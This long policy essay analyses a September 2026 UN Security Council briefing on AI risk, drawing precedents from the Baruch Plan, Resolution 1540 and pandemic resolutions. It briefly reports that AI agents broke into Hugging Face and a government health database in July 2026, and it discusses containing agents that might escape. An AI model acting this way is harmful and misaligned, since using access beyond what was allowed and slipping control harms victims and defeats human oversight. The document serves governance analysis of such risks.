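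Altman also argued that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments should shape them through democratic processes, according to Reuters. He reminded members that competing countries that don't much like each other have sometimes cooperated when a powerful new technology appeared. He gave three principles for AI: people should stay at the centre of decisions about it, everyone should share the gains from scientific progress and growth, and AI should help individuals realise their potential. These principles are so broad that every government in the room could have agreed to them, so they would settle very few disputes.

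### Amodei: start with a ban on AI-made bioweapons

Amodei began with the benefits of AI, describing a molecular machine that Anthropic had just announced, which might be a new way to edit genes and could have uses in gene therapy. He then said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly.

He started with the proposal he thought countries could accept most easily, a set of narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was a system that would let states evaluate what frontier models can do and verify that others were keeping their agreements. The third was common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with notification of incidents.

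The narrow ban would be the easiest of these to agree on because most of it already exists. Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids them to develop or keep biological weapons, with or without AI. A new agreement would be useful mainly if it required governments to ensure that companies' models do not help anyone make such weapons. The convention also shows why Amodei's second proposal is difficult. It has never had an inspection system because its members could not agree on one, even though biology laboratories are physical places that inspectors can visit. To verify another country's AI models, a government would need access to systems that companies and intelligence services guard closely.

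A ban on bioweapons also does nothing about loss of control, the main subject of the meeting. Amodei may have seen the ban as a way to get states used to cooperating before they took on harder problems. Arms control commonly starts this way, but states often never reach the harder agreement.

### Delangue: openness and unequal power

Although his company had been the victim in July, Delangue spoke in favour of openness, drew attention to the imbalance of power in AI, and warned against narratives based on fear. According to 尚 and 谭, he still agreed with the other three briefers that the rapid development of AI creates risks and problems for regulators.

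Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, so Delangue's view matches his company's interest, as Altman's and Amodei's views match theirs. His view may still be right, since outsiders who can examine a model don't have to rely on its developer for information about it. Bengio also wanted science to be independent of the companies. He and Delangue would find it harder to agree about open release. Nobody can recall a model once it has been published for download, and users can often remove its safeguards. But the kind of licence Bengio proposed would probably prevent the open release of the most capable models, which could leave them under the control of the few companies whose power worried both men.

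### What the permanent members said

The permanent members sent representatives of different ranks. France and the United Kingdom sent their foreign ministers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States, as he had in 2025. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, spoke for China, which had sent an executive vice foreign minister the year before. Russia sent only a deputy ambassador, so neither Beijing nor Moscow seems to have wanted to add to the meeting's prestige.

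Barrot asked for more than any other permanent member. He said companies should develop AI capabilities only as fast as people learn to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN framework, strengthen safeguards and build a global mechanism for governing AI. He compared the present with the beginning of the atomic age, when governments also had to regulate a technology to get its benefits and avoid the worst outcomes. He mentioned HAL 9000, the computer that turns against its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

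The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said AI companies' leaders were warning governments that they could not be left to prevent disaster by themselves, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and to guard better against accidents. He argued that without regulation, countries would not get the technology's full benefits. This was a new emphasis for Britain. But he pointed to Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, as the source of common safety standards, and not to the Council.

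Kratsios accepted that people were worried about controlling AI, but said this was no reason to pause its development or constrain it with new structures of global governance. He warned that international dialogue on AI, in the Council or elsewhere, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by the Center on International Cooperation). He told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the technology's benefits.

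The US administration had taken this position before the meeting. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had urged governments to see AI mainly as an opportunity and a source of growth, and to work through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The day before the Council met, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology while it competed with China. He called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Kratsios therefore could not have supported a Council text that mentioned global rules.

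The Russian speaker said the most important way to reduce the risks was to ensure human control over what AI does. He said states should decide on those controls nationally, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, consensus-based and between governments. Each condition limits what the Council could do. If states set their own controls, an international body can require little of them. Consensus would give every participant a veto. The demand for talks between governments also fits poorly with a meeting where three of the four briefers ran companies.

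### Where the United States and China differed

Fu called for international solidarity and cooperation and said that countries should give development and security equal weight. He wanted AI to benefit humanity and support peace and prosperity. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), the United States rejected international AI controls, while China called for shared global governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China's position more cautiously, as not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN framework.

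China thus supported a worldwide body or set of rules to govern AI, provided this happened through the UN, while the United States opposed the idea in any forum. This disagreement is narrower than the one some readers might infer from the headlines, that China wants safety and America doesn't.

China supports global governance of AI, but we cannot infer from this how strict it would want the rules to be. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) said in May that global governance of AI had to keep pace with the technology. He was speaking to a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire and use AI, and he linked the subject to the UN's development goals. Governance in this sense is at least as much about access to AI as about restricting what it does. A government can support it without accepting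 Bengio's licences or any limit on its own companies.

Even as Kratsios spoke against global governance, the United States and China were discussing a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Both governments could apparently accept a small bilateral arrangement, but they disagreed on whether the other 191 UN members should have a say.

This makes the American position the more immediate obstacle for the Council. The US would probably veto a text that called for global rules. China might support such a text, but it would probably ask for language on development and equal access to technology, which could lose the sponsors some Western votes.

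### The elected members and the missing text

Neither AP's report nor Xinhua's Chinese-language report quotes any of the ten elected members, who hold two-thirds of the votes, though such omissions are typical of news coverage. Denmark and Greece were probably sympathetic to France's initiative, since they had backed the joint statement of December 2025. Pakistan and Somalia had raised concerns about autonomous weapons and digital colonialism in the 2025 debate, and a year was too short for those concerns to go away. This was the first high-level meeting on AI for the five members that joined in January 2026, and their views will matter more in 2027 than those of the five about to leave.

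States outside the Council took less part than in 2025, when South Korea held an open debate. France chose a briefing, which gave the four outside speakers more prominence but produced less evidence of the wider membership's views. Governments could also speak that week in the General Assembly's general debate, where AI came up in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Many of the concerns raised were about dangers other than losing control of AI. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned that AI might soon decide what happens on the battlefield, and Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of "killer robots". Guterres had also named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

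There is no sign that the Council adopted a text on 23 September or that any member proposed one. AP and Xinhua reported on the speeches but mentioned no resolution or statement, which would have been the main news if the Council had agreed on one. France had good reasons not to propose one. The United States had come to warn against any drift towards global governance and could have blocked either a statement or a resolution, and a public defeat would have been worse for France than having no text.

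The Council could agree on texts that month. The presidential statement on terrorism was due on 11 September, at a meeting where Global Issues expected briefers to discuss militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit people and plan attacks. But terrorism has been on the Council's agenda for decades and no member defends it, while loss of control of AI has no comparable history there. Loss of control also directly involves American companies, which makes it much harder for the United States to treat it as somebody else's problem.

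### Reactions, and the suspicion of marketing

Barrot judged the meeting a success. He wrote in October that it marked the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was "irreversible". Calling it a first stage is reasonable as a statement of what France hopes to do, but "irreversible" is hard to defend, since the Council has dropped subjects before and nothing at the 23 September meeting obliges it to return to this one.

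Daniel Forti, who follows the UN at the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, was more careful, telling the AP reporters that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of global discussions on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) argued that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping. The United States is isolated, at least in the positions that governments state publicly, but this has a limited effect in the Council, where it has a veto.

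People have also long doubted AI executives' motives, suspecting that their companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. Bengio raised this with the Council himself. He said he understood why many people suspected "a marketing stunt", but that the agents' behaviour was well documented and many independent experts had validated it.

This is a good answer to one version of the suspicion, that OpenAI exaggerated the July break-in. Hugging Face, the victim, compiled its own timeline, and the Scientific Panel also described the episode. A company that wanted good publicity would also be unlikely to choose an unauthorised break-in at another firm, or at a government's health database. Bengio's warnings are hard to see as advertising too, because in the same speech he accused the companies of taking "reckless risks with humanity's fate".

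His answer works less well against a second version, in which the incidents are real but the companies still gain from how they describe them. Large developers can afford licences, audits and insurance much more easily than small competitors. They may therefore welcome rules that keep others out, and a government that adopts their proposals may end up protecting their position. The record of the incidents can't settle whether this will happen, because it depends on how governments write the rules. Bengio's insistence on experts who are independent of the companies would help. The common standards that Altman and Amodei request could either help or make the problem worse, depending largely on whom governments involve in setting them.

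## The atomic energy plan of 1946 and the Soviet veto

Barrot compared AI with the beginning of the atomic age, when the UN tried very early to control a dangerous technology and failed. The General Assembly adopted the UN's first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, on 24 January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima. The resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose how countries could exchange basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic bombs from national arsenals and protect states that kept the rules from states that broke them. Forty-seven of the 51 members voted in favour and none against, according to the General Assembly's voting summary.

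The Assembly tied the Commission closely to the Security Council. Each of the Council's members, then 11, had a seat, and so did Canada even when it was not on the Council. The Commission reported to the Council, which could keep its reports secret. On matters affecting security, the Commission took directions from the Council and was accountable to it. The UN's present bodies on AI, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, do not answer to the Council. The great powers did not argue about the venue in 1946, whereas Russia has done so over AI. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had jointly proposed the Commission in Moscow the month before the Assembly created it.

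### Baruch's plan

In March 1946 a group of advisers to the American government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb, completed a detailed plan called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspection alone could not keep countries from making bombs, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The plants would be spread among countries so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

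According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the Commission, made the scheme tougher on violators and friendlier to private business. He presented it on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch believed that only an agency at the front of the field would recognise misuse.

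This made inspection much simpler. Only the authority could lawfully run a plant that produced bomb material, so any other such plant would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Inspectors would not have to work out what each country intended to do with its plant, as they would if many countries could lawfully run one.

Baruch also wanted governments to agree in advance on penalties for five kinds of offence, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the authority's work. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said. He stressed that he wanted to limit the veto only on this subject. He wanted the limit because he estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and the Council could easily spend much of that time arguing.

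The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the whole system was working. President Truman refused to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The American army was also shrinking fast, and *International Control*, a history by the US Energy Department's information office (OSTI), explains that the government saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe.

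The Soviet Union had good reason to dislike the order of the plan's steps. The first was a survey of uranium and other resources, so the Soviets would have had to reveal secrets while the United States still had all its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have walked away partway through and lost little.

### The Soviet answer

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Under his plan, as reported in the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would first agree to outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations. Only the United States had any stocks. Gromyko wanted to keep the veto "in any circumstances".

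Other members of the Commission preferred the American plan. Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico had all spoken in its support, according to a secret cable from Australian diplomats, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946). The Soviet Union could therefore expect to lose most votes, and without the veto it would have had to trust its rivals to decide whether it had broken the rules.

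In July Gromyko denied that he wanted to leave punishment to national courts. He said that the Council could impose sanctions but that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. His proposal kept the veto, so the Council could have punished most countries but not the two that mattered most, the United States and the Soviet Union.

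The Soviet position on inspection later softened. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. The following month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, placed within the Council's system. He may never have meant to accept such control in practice. In August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

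Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had little strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. Baruch therefore made an agreement harder to reach, for little benefit, by insisting on the veto's removal. But dropping that demand would probably not have saved the plan, because by mid-1946, in their account, the American government was negotiating only for propaganda and the Soviet government had similar motives.

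### Ten to nothing, then a veto

On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report based largely on Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). Gromyko agreed that inspectors could make their everyday decisions by majority, but he objected to sanctions without a veto, which he said contradicted the UN Charter and undermined the basis of the Council's work. The Dutch delegate considered asking for a separate vote on the veto clauses but dropped the idea. Such a vote would have shown how much the members agreed on.

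The vote did not settle the matter, because the Commission could only make recommendations. The Council asked it for a second report in March 1947, and the talks continued with little hope of success. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission recommended suspending its negotiations until the permanent members found a basis for agreement.

The United States then sought a Council vote that it expected to lose. In a June 1948 telegram, *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative*, State Department officials told the US delegation to hold the debate before July, when Ukraine, then a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, would take over the Council presidency. They wanted to draw the world's attention to the Soviet refusal and prepare for a debate in the General Assembly. They thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to vote in favour, and had a second resolution ready for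 use after the veto.

On 22 June, as expected, nine members voted to approve the Commission's main findings and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against, according to the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948). The Soviet veto blocked little more than an endorsement, because creating the authority required a treaty. Ukraine's delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, compared the American plan to Chicago butchers who, faced with a ban on slaughtering cattle, insist on first controlling the ore used to make their knives.

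Canada then proposed simply sending the reports to the General Assembly. Gromyko argued that this too was a matter of substance, which would have allowed him to veto it, but he abstained and the proposal passed with nine votes. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the Commission in 1952.

France avoided such a defeat in September 2026 by not proposing a text. A future sponsor could instead do what the United States did in 1948 and force an opponent to publicly veto a resolution, this time on AI. That would put the disagreement on record, but the Soviet Union did not change its policy after the 1948 vote, and there is little reason to expect that the United States would do so today.

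### The agency that came afterwards

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has much less power than Baruch's authority would have had. It promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and inspects nuclear material, but governments own the plants. Under Article XII of its statute, inspectors report a breach to the agency's head, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of member states. The board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. No state has a veto on the board, but the permanent members keep theirs over the Council's response. This is close to what Gromyko accepted in December 1946, which was majority decisions on inspection and a veto on punishment.

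North Korea's case shows how slowly this can work. In April 1993 the board reported the country to the Council for refusing inspectors access to two suspected sites. The Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology, and the others agreed not to acquire weapons and to accept the agency's safeguards, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises are the Council's permanent members, and they can keep their military programmes away from inspectors. Governments thus never solved the problem of enforcing nuclear rules against a permanent member,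 but built a system that mostly avoids it.

### What carries over to AI

That way out would be much less useful for AI, because the leading developers are in the United States and China, which both have a veto. An AI agency that could refer breaches to the Council, as some people have proposed, might help against a smaller state, but it could not make the Council punish the United States or China, where a dangerous system is most likely to appear.

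Rivalry is also likely to cause similar arguments about who goes first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to secure American dominance, and that rivals will not consider an AI plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. China might see a licensing system designed around today's American companies the same way. In 1946 the United States, then the leading country, proposed international control on terms that suited it. The American government now rejects international control of AI altogether, which makes agreement even harder.

 

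Limits on AI may be even harder to verify than limits on uranium. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) says that atomic bombs are expensive and difficult to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Data and algorithms are practically impossible to control, but only a few companies make the chips that frontier AI needs, according to CyberScoop. Baruch's shortcut still wouldn't work well, because a plant that makes bomb material has few innocent uses, whereas a data centre full of advanced chips may be running ordinary commercial services. Inspectors would learn very little from finding one. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* warns that some problems in verifying limits on AI may have no technical solution. It also finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

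Private companies develop most advanced AI, while governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology. This helps in one respect, since a government can license and fine a company more easily than it can restrain its own army. But Baruch wanted his authority to know more about atomic energy than anyone else, and an AI agency with the same aim would have to compete with some of the richest companies in the world for experts.

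AI models are also harder to track than uranium because they can be copied. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, notice that some is missing and sometimes recover it. Someone who steals a finished AI model leaves the original in place and can make more copies, so nobody can be sure of finding them all. Baruch thought that even a year's warning was too short for a Council debate, and a thief with enough computing power could use a stolen model almost at once.

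His penalties were also meant for governments that decided to cheat, whereas a company could lose control of an AI system by mistake. The threat of punishment could make the company more careful beforehand but could not stop the system afterwards.

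## Resolution 1540 and laws made by the Council

A general rule on a dangerous technology normally requires a treaty, which each government can decide whether to join. Baruch's authority would have required one too. In 2001 the Council began to impose some general rules on every state without waiting for a treaty.

The Council first did this against terrorism. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 in a meeting that lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The resolution ordered all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Until then the Council had used its Chapter VII powers in response to particular crises, but this resolution applied everywhere and had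 no end date. Costa Rica's representative, quoted in Talmon (2005), said the Council had for the first time "enacted legislation for the rest of the international community". Musmeci (2023) points out in *Taking Stock* that some of the duties came from a treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had joined by then. The resolution did not define terrorism, so governments had considerable freedom to decide whom their new laws covered.

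### From a speech to a unanimous vote

Resolution 1540 came from the fear that terrorists or traffickers would get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council to make states criminalise the spread of such weapons, control exports and secure dangerous materials. The existing treaties dealt mainly with governments and much less with private groups.

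The request soon looked more urgent. Pakistan admitted that A. Q. Khan, the father of its nuclear weapons programme, had been involved in an international network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya, as the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. The case showed that private traders could supply nuclear equipment, but the customers were governments, so it did not show that terrorists could build a bomb. Britain had a closer example in the chemical attacks in Japan in the 1990s, when a religious cult made its own nerve gas.

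The United States circulated a draft in December 2003, and the permanent members discussed it for months before the elected members could join in, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. Six countries outside the Council then asked for an open debate. It took place on 22 April 2004, and 36 non-members spoke, according to the United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004).

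The sponsors revised the text three times. China had them delete a reference to interdiction (stopping suspicious shipments in transit). Pakistan had only just dismantled Khan's network, and it welcomed the new word "henceforth", which made clear that the resolution did not apply to past events. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes how the initiative narrowed into a code of conduct that the five permanent members could agree on.

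All 15 members voted for Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, according to the official record of the Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). The sponsors were the Philippines, Romania, Spain and every permanent member except China. Russia, which now objects to the Council as a venue for AI, helped start the initiative and argued in the open debate that the Council had a duty to act. That objection therefore can't come from a general belief that the Council should stay away from dangerous technologies.

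### What the resolution requires

*Resolution 1540 (2004)* opens by affirming that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. The Council made this finding about a general danger, without naming a country, and then used Chapter VII to impose three main duties.

First, states must not give any support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, transfer or use these weapons. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The term therefore covers a company, or a scientist who sells secrets without permission, as well as a terrorist group.

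States must also adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use the weapons. The laws must cover attempts to do any of this, and anyone who assists or finances it.

The third duty takes the most work, because it requires controls over the things people need to make the weapons. A country with laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens has to know what they hold and guard it. Countries also need border checks against trafficking and controls on exports and on goods that only pass through their ports. These trade controls must also cover the financing, the transport and the final user of the goods. A country with a busy port therefore has a lot to do even if it has no weapons programme.

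Resolution 1540 lets governments choose how to comply. It requires "appropriate effective" laws and measures but doesn't define how effective they must be. It only encourages states to draw up control lists of goods that exporters need a licence to sell.

Some governments feared that the reference to Chapter VII could become an excuse for military action, an understandable worry a year after the invasion of Iraq. Brazil argued that Article 25 of the Charter already made Council decisions binding, so the sponsors did not need to invoke Chapter VII. France and Spain wanted the reference for legal clarity and as a political signal. Britain assured the critics that any enforcement would require a new Council decision.

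### A committee that outlived its two years

The Council set up a committee of all 15 members, for no more than two years, to monitor how states carry out the resolution. The committee decides everything unanimously, as France's ambassador told the Council in 2004. It collects states' reports and puts governments that need help in touch with governments and organisations that offer it. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) judged that the resolution's effectiveness would depend largely on whether the committee and supportive states could get governments everywhere to carry it out.

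The Council has kept the committee going ever since, and in November 2022 it extended the mandate by ten years, to 30 November 2032, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes the negotiations as difficult, but the vote was unanimous, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine only nine months earlier. The permanent members evidently still saw a common interest in keeping these weapons from terrorists.

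By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one report, according to the chair of the 1540 Committee. The United Nations recorded that only 48 states had put forward national plans for carrying out the resolution. Neither figure measures how many laboratories lock up their pathogens. A report describes the measures that a government has taken or plans to take, and it can include a law that nobody enforces.

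The committee also depends on the Council's ordinary politics. In 2025 members did not appoint committee chairs until 29 May, a delay that Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) calls unprecedented. The 1540 Committee's annual briefing slipped to August. The committees again had no chairs in March 2026, so the United States gave the briefing as Council president, according to *1540 in Focus* (2026), the newsletter of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It reported 26 outreach events since the previous August and the committee's first technical guide to export controls. The guide is voluntary and came more than 20 years after the duty it explains. A comprehensive review of how well states have carried out the resolution is due in 2027.

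### Fifteen states making law for the rest

Most critics of Resolution 1540 agreed with its aim but objected that 15 governments were making law for the UN's other 176 members at the time.

India's ambassador said that the Council was increasingly assuming legislative powers and could upset its balance with the General Assembly. India had led two Assembly resolutions on the same danger, both adopted by consensus, but Assembly resolutions do not bind states as Council resolutions can. Indonesia argued that states take on legal obligations voluntarily, and Iran said that the Charter had not made the Council a global legislature. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said that a body in which five nuclear powers have a veto should not oversee disarmament for everyone else. South Africa complained that the draft ignored the spread of weapons by governments.

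The objection is also practical, because parliaments and police forces have to carry out what the Council decides, and they may do it badly if they think a few powerful countries forced it on them. New Zealand backed the resolution as a stopgap but warned that it would fail unless member states accepted it.

The sponsors replied that they had consulted widely, and Britain called the effort unprecedented. The process was better than the one for Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted without any prior public debate. But Germany's ambassador described six months of talks among the sponsors, followed by four weeks in which everyone else could improve the text. The text changed in meaningful ways during those four weeks, but its basic design was already in place.

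They also argued that the treaties had a gap. Akram disagreed, saying that existing treaties already required most of the national laws in question. This was true for chemical and biological weapons, whose treaties do require members to pass such laws. But a treaty does not bind states that haven't joined it, and neither Pakistan nor India had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Resolution 1540 did not make them join, but it did require them to keep nuclear weapons and materials out of private hands.

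Urgency was probably the argument that won over the doubters. Singapore's ambassador agreed that a treaty would be ideal but thought it could take years, and he warned that "time is not on our side". Switzerland accepted lawmaking by the Council only in exceptional circumstances, and the Philippines and Algeria also called the step exceptional. Akram voted in favour and hoped that new treaties would soon relieve the Council of the task. The resolution is still in force, and the committee is now due to run for 28 years in all. Governments that accept an emergency law on AI should expect it to last, even if its sponsors call it temporary.

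States disagreed at the vote about whether the Council was legislating. Pakistan said the Council "cannot legislate for the world", while Spain, one of the sponsors, said it was "legislating for the entire international community".

International lawyers disagree about whether a threat to the peace can be a general danger or must be a specific situation. In Musmeci's account of the debate, supporters of the broader view point out that nothing in the Charter forbids general measures and that Article 41 gives only examples of what the Council may do. Talmon argues that the Council must be able to deal with abstract threats as well as specific ones. Opponents such as the Italian jurist Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz reply that Chapter VII lets the Council restore peace in a given case, much as police restore order, but gives it no power to write laws.

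Musmeci reads the Charter as the opponents do. But he also finds that states have widely welcomed the Council's later general resolutions on people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, and he thinks this practice now counts in interpreting Article 41. Acceptance by governments matters a great deal because no court routinely reviews the Council's decisions. His evidence comes from counter-terrorism, so it would help the sponsors of a resolution on terrorists who use AI much more than the sponsors of one on how companies build AI.

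### What Resolution 1540 already does about AI

Morocco suggested a 1540-style approach to AI in 2025, but Resolution 1540 itself already applies to some uses of AI. The laws it requires states to pass prohibit making a biological weapon, whether the maker learned how from a chatbot or a textbook. They also prohibit knowingly adapting an AI model to help the maker. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the resolution therefore covers much of the ban on AI-made bioweapons that Amodei proposed.

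The resolution's controls on materials and equipment also remain useful. An attacker may learn from an AI system how to grow a pathogen, but still needs samples, equipment and somewhere to work. If AI makes the knowledge easier to get, it becomes more important for laboratories and suppliers to check who gets the rest.

The resolution does much less about a company whose general-purpose model helps an attacker without the company's knowledge. Such a company has probably not "assisted" anyone in the criminal sense, and nothing clearly obliges it to test the model first. States do have to control "related materials", which include technology that people could use to design these weapons, but only if treaties or other multilateral arrangements cover the technology or it appears on a national control list. No government has to put AI models with dangerous biological abilities on its list, but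 if one did, the resolution's controls would apply to those models in that country.

States could close part of this gap without a new resolution. The committee could discuss AI in its 2027 review and publish advice on which models belong on control lists, as it did for export controls in general. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) recommends this sort of adaptation because the permanent members would not agree on a new AI body. All 15 members would still have to consent, and states could ignore the advice.

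### A sketch of an AI version

A new resolution could go further by mirroring each duty in Resolution 1540. The table sketches one version for AI-assisted biological weapons and another for loss of control.

| Duty in Resolution 1540 | For AI-assisted biological weapons | For loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors seeking the weapons | Give them no models, computing power or technical help | Give no public money or computing power to developers that lack basic safeguards |
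| Forbid and punish private acquisition, assistance and financing | Punish people who use AI to make such weapons or knowingly supply a model for it | Punish developers that train or run high-risk systems without the required safeguards |
| Account for, secure and guard materials | Make developers test models for dangerous biological abilities before release and protect the model files from theft | Make developers contain and monitor AI agents and keep a reliable way to stop them |
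| Control borders and exports | License transfers of the most dangerous models and check who rents large amounts of computing power | License transfers of systems that the recipient could not control |
| Report to a committee | Report on national laws within six months | Report on national laws, and quickly on serious incidents |

The biological version would be a fairly modest legal step. The Council has already found that the proliferation of biological weapons threatens peace, so the sponsors could reuse that finding. The main addition would be the duty on developers to test and protect their models.

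There is also good reason to want such a duty in every country, because if one country lets a company publish a dangerous model, people in all the others can download it. Singapore's argument about treaties applies here too, since model developers work much faster than treaty negotiators.

The hard part would be deciding which models are dangerous enough. Resolution 1540 could refer to treaties and export lists that specialists had worked on for years, and AI has no equivalent that most governments accept. The Council could leave the threshold to each state, as Resolution 1373 in effect did with the definition of terrorism. That would make the text easier to adopt, but a developer could then release a model from whichever country set the loosest threshold. Some governments might also use a vague threshold to restrict software they dislike for other reasons.

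### Why loss of control needs different rules

Resolution 1540 covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used none of these, so the resolution did not apply to them. To cover such agents, the Council would need to make a new finding that losing control of AI systems can threaten the peace. The Center on International Cooperation considers the Council's thinking on AI and Article 39 underdeveloped.

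Resolution 1540's criminal laws would also do little good here because, like Baruch's penalties, they target people who break the rules on purpose. The resolution's duty to secure materials is a better model. A laboratory has to guard its pathogens whether or not anyone there means harm, and a developer could have a similar duty to contain its AI systems. But an AI system, unlike a stored pathogen, could try to escape, so the developer's safeguards would have to improve along with its systems.

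The objection to Council legislation would also be stronger for AI. In 2004 the Council added duties to those in treaties that most states had already joined. No treaty sets out how developers must keep control of advanced AI, so the Council's 15 members would have to write the basic rules.

The burden of rules on loss of control would also fall on different countries, most heavily on the United States and China. Resolution 1540 was fairly easy for the permanent members to support, because it mostly required other states to adopt the kind of controls that the permanent members already had. Even Pakistan said it already met most of the requirements.

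Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor also causes a problem, because it leaves out governments' own weapons programmes. South Africa criticised this exclusion, which the nuclear powers presumably required. The exclusion makes some sense if the worry is terrorists. But an AI system that escapes from a military laboratory could do as much damage as one that escapes from a company, so a resolution on loss of control would have to bind governments in their own research as well.

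## AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19 as threats to the peace

Resolution 1540 deals with people who seek weapons of mass destruction. The Council has also adopted resolutions on dangers that nobody intends. The clearest examples are those on AIDS in 2000, Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020. They are relevant to AI because a company could lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm.

### Al Gore's meeting on AIDS

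The United States held the Council presidency in January 2000 and devoted the month to Africa. On 10 January Vice President Al Gore chaired a debate on AIDS that lasted more than seven hours and had over 40 speakers, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS on Peace and Security* (2000). The Council had never before discussed a health issue as a threat to peace and security.

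Secretary-General Kofi Annan told members that AIDS had killed about ten times as many people in Africa the year before as armed conflict had. The disease was overwhelming health services, killing teachers and leaving millions of orphans. He argued that the resulting social and economic crises threatened political stability, and that the conflicts that followed spread the virus further as soldiers and refugees moved around. Annan was asking the Council to act on AIDS because of the conflicts it might cause. Barrot made the same kind of argument about AI in 2026.

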